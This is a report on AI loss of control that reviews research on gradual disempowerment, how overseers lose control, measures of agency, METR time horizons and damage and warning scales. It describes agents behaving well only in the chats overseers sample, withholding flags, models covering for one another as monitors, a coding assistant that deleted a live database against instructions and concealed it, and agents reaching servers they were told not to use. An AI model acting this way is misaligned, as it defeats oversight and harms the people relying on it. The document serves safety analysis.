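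They argue that these institutions serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses depend on people both to do the work and to buy the results. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. States that live on oil revenue show that a government can become less answerable to its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes. Culture has a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, but such an ideology might survive if AI systems could spread it without human followers.

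Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to repair another could backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, but the government would no longer depend on their work. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Any firm or country that held back from replacing workers with AI would fall behind its competitors.

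This is passive loss of control on the scale of a civilisation. Evidence that it has begun is thin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, suggests a possible link between those patterns and this wider loss of control: if teams of people and AI produced work that departed from human values but outcompeted people working alone, a growing amount of important work could depart from those values too. The paper describes the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and pervasive than any disempowerment in a single conversation.

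Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Its society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, resist and change their minds. People also react to what they expect to happen. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval before AI itself does. This is a strong objection to a smooth, steady decline, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Jedlička thinks the resulting conflict could be among the most serious disruptions.

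*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI is therefore not enough to establish the danger. A country that ran its tax office on AI but could still staff it with people within a year would meet neither condition.

The most useful result for opponents of the distinction comes from *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that a single agent trying to promote human welfare could find it rational to leave people with formal authority that no longer has any force. Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition among many systems could lead to the same end state. *The Veto Variable* concludes that the proper object of concern is the end state rather than any one route to it. That is a sensible way to decide what to fear,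 but it is less help in choosing a response, because retraining one agent would not relieve the competitive pressure on thousands of companies.

### How overseers lose control of a wider system

Engineers who investigate accidents often find that no single part was to blame. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STAMP, a method based on this insight, to AI. STAMP treats an organisation and its machines as a control loop, in which a controller sends commands, a process carries them out, and sensors report back. Control fails when the loop no longer keeps the process within its safety limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

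The paper works through one hypothetical case. An intelligence agency has legal access to the chats of suspected terrorists, and an AI agent reads them and flags any bomb plot. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the agent's results with tips from other sources. They can then adjust the agent or take it out of service. The loss they want to prevent is a bomb going off in a crowded place.

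Several of the failures start with the overseers. They might miscalculate the agent's error rate, or rely on the agent so heavily that they tolerate its mistakes. Their understanding of the agent might be out of date, because its abilities have changed or the suspects have adopted new code words. An update might spend weeks in testing and approval while plots discussed in the new code words go unnoticed. Barrett and colleagues also warn that organisations relax their safety rules after a period without accidents, mistaking luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary.

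Other failures start with the agent. It might have learned in training to value privacy, and so withhold flags that would identify someone. It might work out which chats the overseers will sample and behave well only in those. In one variant, the agent has found better warning signs than the terms its overseers chose, and forcing it back to their list makes a missed plot more likely.

Since the case is hypothetical, it can't show how often any of these failures happens. The analysis also leaves out malicious people and interactions between several agents, so it doesn't test Ngo's claim directly. But it does show that a missed plot could have a dozen causes, only one of them a deceptive agent. Tips from outside the system help because they can expose a missed plot whether the agent was hiding it or the overseers had failed to update their list.

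### What intent still decides

The best defence of the distinction allows for cases that don't fit one category. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate misuse from misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, because a bad human actor and a bad AI actor call for different safeguards. Their other two areas are mistakes, in which the AI doesn't know it is causing harm, and structural risks, in which no single agent is at fault. Gradual disempowerment is mostly a structural risk. Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap and leave gaps. If a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it steal its own model weights (the numbers that make up the model), they would start by combining the safeguards for misuse and misalignment.

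To prevent misuse, they want to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, by vetting users, securing the weights and training the model to refuse. To guard against misalignment, they would treat the model as an insider they don't fully trust and limit its access. They would use monitoring against both risks, as Ngo would expect, but it may not work equally well in both cases. The July essay argues that today's models fail at the task they were given, or pursue it in the wrong way, without secretly pursuing some unrelated goal. That makes it reasonable to use one model to check another. If models came to share a hidden goal, they might cover for one another, and adding more of them as monitors would not help.

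Intent also determines who can be deterred. The prospect of prison may deter a blackmailer, but it doesn't deter an agent. That threat can still influence the person who runs the agent, so the mixed cases need rules about negligence as well as crime.

Investigators also need to know whether the behaviour would recur without the person. In the MJ Rathbun case, they could run the agent hundreds of times with the default configuration file and hundreds more with the operator's version, rejecting its code each time. If it attacked people only with the operator's file, the file would be the main problem. If it also attacked people with the default file, other users would be at risk. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company could have found this out from its own records alone.

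The strongest reason to keep the categories apart is that a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An agent that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to ignore an order to stop, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. A regulator who counted only "harm by agents" might not notice that reducing one kind of harm was increasing the other.

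The distinction matters less in law than one might expect. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In a Californian lawsuit, MJ Rathbun's operator could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but could argue that nobody would have foreseen the attack. Criminal law, however, often depends on intent. The financial firm in the story of the trader was probably negligent, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that it broke the law wilfully.

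| Decision | Does it depend on whether a person intended the harm? |
|---|---|
| Halting an attack in progress | No. Disconnecting the machine works whoever gave the first instruction |
| Repairing the flaw that let the agent in | No. Any later intruder could use it |
| Limiting an agent's permissions in advance | Mostly no. A smaller reach limits criminals, careless users and misaligned agents alike |
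| Closing one account or withdrawing the model | Yes. Closing the account is enough only if the behaviour came from that user |
| Training a model to be more obedient | Yes. Obedience helps against misalignment but can help a criminal too |
| Compensating victims | Partly. Intent can affect how a court divides the blame |
| Bringing criminal charges | Usually |

The decisions that don't depend on intent tend to come first, often within minutes. The others can wait for an investigation, so whoever stops an agent should preserve its logs, its configuration file and a record of which model it was running. In the kidnapping story, the terrorists halted their agent and erased its logs, which held the only record of where the victim was.

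## When does an AI system count as an agent?

Any rule about AI agents, such as a duty to keep their logs, must define which systems it covers, but computer scientists have never agreed on a definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven from the field. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes thermostats. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), which OpenAI published in 2023, is stricter. It defines an agentic system as one that keeps acting towards its goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance.

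Part of the disagreement is about what agency is. On one view, a system is an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume it has a goal. On another, agency is a fact about cause and effect that an experiment could uncover. On a third, "agent" is shorthand for several features that vary independently, so a yes-or-no answer would leave out most of what matters.

### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

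The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the predictive approach the "intentional stance" in a 1987 book of that name. Someone who takes this stance towards a system assumes it has a goal and expects it to do whatever serves that goal. If such predictions work better than ones based on the system's mechanism, the system counts as an agent.

A chess program that "wants" to win, in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, is easy to classify as an agent. Nobody could work out its next move by following its millions of calculations by hand, but anyone who assumes it is trying to win can rule out most of the legal moves. Describing a thermostat as having a goal adds nothing, because "it switches the heater on below 20°C" is as short as "it wants the room at 20°C" and predicts its behavior just as well.

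Awkwardly, whether a system counts as an agent then depends on who is asking. An engineer who understood a program completely could predict its behavior without mentioning goals, while its users could not. For language models this difference is currently small, because even their developers cannot work out a model's next action from the billions of numbers inside it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They pick a goal that the system might have and build a model of how something pursuing that goal would choose. The model can have any level of competence, from random to perfect, but is otherwise as random as possible. They then measure how much better it predicts the system's actual choices than chance does. For one choice among n options, the formula is:

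goal-directedness = average of [log₂ m(choice) − log₂ (1/n)]

Here m(choice) is the probability the model assigned to the option the system took, at the level of competence that best predicts the system's choices. For a series of decisions, the terms are added together. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

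Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best model assigns that choice a probability of 0.9, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choice is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Guessing at random gives log₂ 0.5, which is −1. The difference is 0.53 bits per choice.

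| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Goal-directedness (bits per choice) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

The bits measure evidence that the mouse's behavior is not due to chance. If the mouse reaches the cheese in nine trials out of ten, that particular sequence is about 40 times as likely under the 90% model as under chance. The mouse in the first row avoids the cheese nine times out of ten and scores just as high, because the measure only reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would distinguish the two mice.

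The measure gives a system a score of zero for a goal it cannot affect, and the score stays the same if the goal is expressed in different units. Investigators who don't know the system's goal can search a set of candidates. For example, they may suspect that a recommendation system is shaping its users' tastes but not know in which direction.

But this measure compares a goal's predictions of behaviour with chance, whereas Dennett's idea compares them with predictions based on the mechanism. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one scores the full bit for every reading. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts the behaviour well, but something simpler might also predict it well.

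### Ability and effort

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor sense of smell, or it might smell the cheese perfectly well and often wander off. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these cases apart in language models. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

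goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each reading is off by about 10%. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model could identify the two tallest every time but its towers averaged only 16.5 cm, it would have gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.5 cm, for a score of 0.6. A model that measured badly would still score 1 if its towers were as tall as its measuring ability allowed.

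The researchers tested what each model could do by giving it the parts of the job separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness in at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

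The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and the researchers tested only the goal in the instructions. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly. The researchers also could not systematically test models that reason at length before acting, because those models kept making up the results of their actions.

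Everitt and colleagues think an AI would use unsafe means to reach a long-term goal only if it were excessively goal-directed. They point out that ordinary ethics depends on people pursuing their goals only partly. Making money is good, for example, but not by fraud. Weak goal-directedness is still a poor safeguard, because a model that skips measurements might also skip checking whether a database is in use before deleting it.

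Later work has not settled the question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for agency as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards agency but has serious weaknesses, such as narrow experimental settings. The newest systems it covered date from mid-2025, well before the agents of late 2026. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) agrees with Aguirre that good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, and adds that this evidence gets weaker as systems improve. If so, researchers will have to examine models' internals as well as their behaviour.

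### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. This test does not depend on how well an observer can predict the system. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this test, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

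Their worked example is another mouse, this time on ice. It chooses left or right, then goes that way with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. This swaps the two chances of winning, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start choosing left. If it keeps choosing right, it was not choosing right in order to get the cheese.

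The same kind of experiment showed that the agent that ran past the coin was not aiming for it. Kenton and colleagues' test can therefore show both whether a system has a goal and what that goal is.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone doesn't meet this test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the paper counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. It treats most systems trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a program for good results) the same way, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions but the finished program usually doesn't.

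That verdict fits today's language-model agents less well. Their numbers also stay fixed after training, but the record of the job keeps changing, and each new command depends on it. Suppose a company swaps two of an agent's tools, so that "archive" now deletes files and "purge" stores them, and explains the change in the manual. An agent that reads the manual and switches to "purge" to store a file has adapted without retraining, while one that keeps using "archive" is following the name. The same model might pass with these tools and fail with others, so even a yes-or-no test can give mixed results.

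The test also works only if the system can find out about the change. A mouse given only one trial after the cheese moved would have no chance to adapt, and an agent with an out-of-date manual might be mistaken for a non-agent, such as a rock.

### Grading the features

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't look for a single property. They grade a system from 0 to 5 on each of four features:

- **Autonomy** is the ability to act without outside direction. At level 0 the system does only what a person dictates, and at level 5 it performs all tasks without oversight.
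- **Efficacy** is the system's effect on its surroundings. It combines how much the system can change with where it acts: in a simulation, through people who carry out its suggestions, or directly on the physical world.
- **Goal complexity** rises from a single aim pursued directly to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. At level 5 the system can also generate goals of its own.
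- **Generality** is the range of tasks the system can handle, from one speciality to everything the human mind can do.

A Waymo self-driving car scored 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but 2 for generality, because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, scored 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality, and 4 for goal complexity, when it had tools.

The table applies their descriptions to a thermostat, a chatbot that answers a single question, and a coding agent that a company leaves running overnight with administrator credentials. The chatbot's grades are the ones Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5. A current model would probably score higher on goal complexity and generality.

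| Feature | Thermostat | Single-answer chatbot | Coding agent overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1: performs one task automatically | 2: writes the answer alone, but a person asks for it and checks it | 4: does the whole job alone, with people stepping in if something goes wrong |
| Efficacy | 3: small effect, but on a physical room | 2: affects the world only through its reader | 4: can make lasting changes to live systems |
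| Goal complexity | 1: one temperature | 3: can break up a request, within limits | 4: plans, tests and revises many linked steps |
| Generality | 1: heating only | 3: several kinds of mental work | 3: several kinds of mental work |

The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on efficacy because it can warm a room and the chatbot cannot. This shows why nobody should add the four grades together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend different safeguards for each. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring and a way to override the system, and more efficacy calls for stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the system did what people wanted, and wide generality means that rules for one industry may not be enough.

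The coding agent doesn't quite fit the efficacy scale because it can delete a database without a human intermediary but doesn't act on physical objects. A 4 seems right because the damage could last, a concern Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress about physical settings.

An agent's autonomy level depends on the company's staffing as much as on the model. Level 4 assumes some human oversight in case the agent behaves abnormally. If everyone is asleep and no alarm will wake them, the agent operates at level 5 overnight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think level 5 is undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and it is reliably aligned, because people lose control of the system at that level.

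Permissions matter just as much. If the company withdraws the agent's credentials and has it send proposed changes to an engineer, efficacy drops from 4 to about 2 and autonomy to 2 or 3, while goal complexity and generality stay the same. A regulator who graded only the model would miss these drops.

Shavit and colleagues' earlier list for OpenAI also has four features: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Independent execution is close to autonomy. Their goal complexity includes the range of goals, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade separately as generality. For assessing safety, environmental complexity is less useful than efficacy. A program that plays every board game expertly handles more complex environments than one that only plays chess, but neither can harm anyone.

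The newer list mainly lacks adaptability, meaning how well a system reacts to the unexpected. This is a serious gap for control because an agent that stops at a failed login is much easier to contain than one that looks for another way in, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could give both the same four grades.

### METR's time horizon

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that one way to measure goal complexity is by how long people need for the tasks a system can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this for software tasks. It records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a shorter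 horizon for 80% success.

An agent with a time horizon of 27 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, which is more than three working days. The agent may finish them much faster than the person would.

Horizons have grown faster than people close to the work expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

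A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To get from 27 hours to 167, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 6.2, or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about nine and a half months. If the trend held, public models would reach a one-month horizon around the beginning of September 2027.

The extrapolation's starting point is less certain than its doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But people differ a lot in speed, and if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow as a group, the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The table shows how an error of that size would change the extrapolation.

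| True horizon in November 2026 | Doublings needed to reach 167 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 |
| 27 hours | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| 62 hours | 1.4 | 5 |

All three rows assume that the trend continues, which it may not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose by a fairly steady amount each time the human time was multiplied by the same factor. This lends slight support to extrapolating the trend, but nobody knows whether month-long tasks will follow the same pattern.

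A more basic problem is that month-long jobs usually involve judgement. METR's November update included some such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

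*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published figures on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's chart and a broader index of AI ability. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to read "one-month horizon" as "can replace an employee for a month". It is less reassuring about loss of control, because some of the most worrying skills are easy to check, such as stealing a password, which can be tested by logging in.

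A time horizon measures how capable an agent is, not whether it obeys its operator. Two agents could both have a horizon of 27 hours even if one stops as soon as its operator tells it to and the other carries on. METR's measure doesn't distinguish them because it records whether an agent completes its task, and nobody orders the agent to stop halfway through. The score also doesn't show what happens in the half of attempts that fail, where one agent may give up and another may wipe the server.

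A long horizon is evidence of only one of the three conditions for loss of control, which is ability. But it makes the other two, propensity and opportunity, matter more. If a supervisor checks on an agent every morning, an agent with a one-hour horizon will often have got stuck overnight, while one with a one-month horizon could have carried out most of a complicated plan.

### A line or a matter of degree

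Shavit and colleagues say there is no clear line between agents and other AI systems, and the evidence supports them. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has no natural cut-off. Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, but the answer for a thermostat changes once its designers are included. Some authors reserve the word "agent" for systems that meet much more demanding conditions. Carlsmith's conditions for a dangerous system include planning and an awareness of what gaining power would make possible, and Richard Ngo proposed in 2020 that a goal-directed system needs six properties, including self-awareness and coherence.

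Rules still need a clear criterion, but it can be narrower than agency. For example, a rule could apply to any AI system that can change a live system without a person's approval. A company can check this by reading a list of permissions, without needing a theory of goals. The rule would cover the overnight coding agent but not the chatbot.

Most safety decisions don't depend on whether a system counts as an agent. Whether to give it an administrator's password, for example, depends on what it could do with the password, how reliable it is and who is watching. A system can also be hard to stop without being an agent. A simple computer worm has one crude aim and would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, yet worms have spread too far for anyone to recall them. Software that nobody would call an agent could also lead to the passive form of loss of control, as in the case of the bank that no longer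 understands its own loans.

The dispute matters when people have to choose a fix. The security firm whose agent went to an insurer's server for a missing file, against instructions, could block that server. If the agent was repeating a pattern from its training, such as trying the last address in its notes, the block would probably be enough. If it chose the server because the file was likely to be there, it may next try the insurer's backup or an employee's laptop. The firm could find out which with a test based on Kenton and colleagues' work. It would move the file in a sealed-off copy of the network, let the agent discover the change, and see whether the agent goes to the new location. If it does, blocking one address at a time won't work, and the firm should allow the agent to reach only the machines on an approved list.

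## When does an agent count as hard to control?

An agent that tracks a missing file to its new location is harder to contain than one that keeps trying an old address. How much harder depends on what its supervisors can see, how fast they can act, and whether they can undo what the agent has done. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject never defines control, which makes it hard to say what people would be losing.

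### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because she couldn't count on winning again. The reliability required varies with the setting. For a piece of equipment, it might mean working 95% of the time. The result must also depend on somebody's efforts, so nobody controls the sunrise.

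Someone can control a system without directing every part of it, as a shepherd with a good dog controls a flock without steering each sheep. But it matters who is in control, and of what. If a delivery driver steals a truck and its parcels, the company has lost control of them to the driver.

On this account, control has four requirements. They apply, for example, when an engineer at an online shop supervises a coding agent that is moving customers' orders to a new database.

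An operator must first be able to set an agent's goal and change it later. If an agent is replacing a database and the owners decide halfway through to keep the old one, the operator must be able to redirect the agent. If it carries on regardless, it is still doing the job it was given, but the operator has lost control of the outcome. In the off-switch game, a machine that is certain it is right gains nothing by letting a person change its course. People can also cause this failure themselves. Chin and colleagues mention organisations that spend so much on an AI system that they are reluctant to replace it when their goals change, and others that overestimate what AI can do and so set goals they cannot reach.

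She also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. She reads the agent's logs, decides whether its work is acceptable, and corrects or stops it if not. Then she checks what her correction did. Any part of the loop can fail. The logs may leave out failed commands, or she may ignore a warning because the last twenty were harmless. She may also decide correctly but tell the agent to stop a minute after the orders have gone out.

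In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the assistant concealed the deletion and wrongly told its user that it couldn't be reversed, which delayed the recovery. The user still had a working way to intervene but didn't know it, because some of their information came from the system that had caused the damage.

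The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever happens. Chin and colleagues take it from Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A heating system needs enough power for a blizzard, and it needs to check the temperature often enough to respond to changes. The engineer's capacity depends mostly on time. Suppose the agent issues 120 commands an hour, she can read only 30 of them properly, and one command in 20 makes a change that nobody can undo.

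| Agents she supervises | Commands per hour | Share she can read | Irreversible commands per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 25% | 6 |
| 5 | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 2.5% | 60 |

If she reads commands at random, she has a 75% chance of missing a harmful one from a single agent. If an approval gate held back only the irreversible commands, she could check all of those from up to five agents. A sixth would overload her, even if it behaved exactly like the others. Chin and colleagues also distinguish the capacity people have from the capacity they use. An engineer who is allowed to halt the agent has less control in practice if she expects her manager to complain about delays.

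Finally, the agent's smaller goals must serve the larger one. The shop wants a new database with every order in it. If the agent deletes the records that are awkward to convert, it will finish sooner but defeat the purpose of the move. Two agents can also work against each other, for instance if one makes backups and the other deletes them to save on storage. Tighter rules would prevent some of this, but they can also block useful work. For example, an agent that can access only two tables in the database cannot repair a broken link in a third.

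These requirements overlap, so it isn't always clear which one has failed. In December 2025 an agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues count this as a failure of goal-setting, because an outage can stop organisations from making decisions and because the agent in effect reset some of Amazon's goals. It seems simpler to call it a failure of intervention, because the agent could run a drastic command and nobody stopped it in time. The four requirements are more useful as a checklist for investigating an incident than as categories for compiling statistics.

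The definition is also so broad that a broken thermostat counts as a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have existed for a long time. They also think people can lose control to AI without the AI gaining any, as when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court. Both points are reasonable, but a government deciding whether to worry needs to distinguish minor losses of control from catastrophic ones.

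### How much control people have lost

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to draw that distinction by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Twelve were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and the researchers rated these on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and any process it has set off. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

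| Degree | Damage | Can people contain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion | Yes, easily and cheaply | A shopping agent buys something when its user had asked it only to find the lowest price |
| Bounded loss of control | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow down, and people eventually take the machines offline |
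| Strict loss of control | Human extinction or something equally permanent | No | No one is left to regain control |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation, so they conclude that deviations shouldn't count as loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it. That is a sensible way to use the words, but the evidence for it is weak. People who write about AI disasters choose large ones, so the absence of small ones is weak evidence about whether control can be lost on a small scale.

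A bigger problem with the two scales is that every scenario gets the same score on both. The scenarios rarely said how hard the harm would be to interrupt, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. Consider an agent that has spread to thousands of computers, resists every attempt to remove it and has so far done $10 million of damage. Its dollar damage makes it a deviation under the scheme, but it could be a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which doesn't depend on damage. Anyone using the scheme should estimate persistence separately, for example in days or in the number of machines people would have to shut down. The scheme also leaves out human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to estimate in dollars, so it is of little use for assessing the passive form of loss of control.

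The warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted from intelligence work are for following the whole field over time. They rest on a distinction between an indicator, which is something to watch for, and an indication, which is a documented case of it. There are seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned;
- manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users or weak supervision;
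- deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, including access and permissions;
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, as the coin-collecting agent did;
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while the system is in use.

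The warning level depends on where the indications turn up, how often, and in what combinations.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
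| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections that don't work, and harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies now, but they report indications from systems in real use, which rules out levels 0 and 1 by their own criteria.

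The deleted database shows how hard it is to be more exact. It was an isolated incident, which suggests level 2. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators in it (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming), which would satisfy part of level 3. It also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it falls short of level 4 mainly because such incidents aren't widespread. Stix and colleagues put the same incident at the bottom of their scale because containing it took few resources. The two assessments are compatible, since the damage was small but the behaviour would have been alarming in a more powerful system. A single level can't express both, and it also mixes how serious the behaviour is with how common it is.

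### Ability, propensity and opportunity

A scale of damage is most useful after something has gone wrong. To judge an agent beforehand, people usually look for the three conditions in the International AI Safety Report: the ability to undermine control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives the agent the opportunity. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that METR and Anthropic both frame such risks similarly, as "means, motive, and opportunity". "Motive" here is best read as a description of behaviour, like "want" in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

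The list is useful in practice because removing any one condition should reduce the danger. The shop could choose a less capable agent, choose one that had stuck to its instructions in thousands of earlier jobs, or give the agent a copy of the orders instead of the originals. Providing a copy is usually the easiest of these to arrange and verify.

Stix and colleagues recommend starting with opportunity because researchers still disagree about which abilities and propensities matter, whereas anyone running an agent can inspect its surroundings today. They divide those surroundings into deployment context, affordances (such as a network connection) and permissions. The deployment context is the agent's job and the place where it does that job. An agent working on a power grid calls for more caution than one working on a website. Affordances and permissions roughly match Bengio and colleagues'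 distinction between access and permissions. Stix and colleagues add that a future system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant more of either, so permissions need checking more than once.

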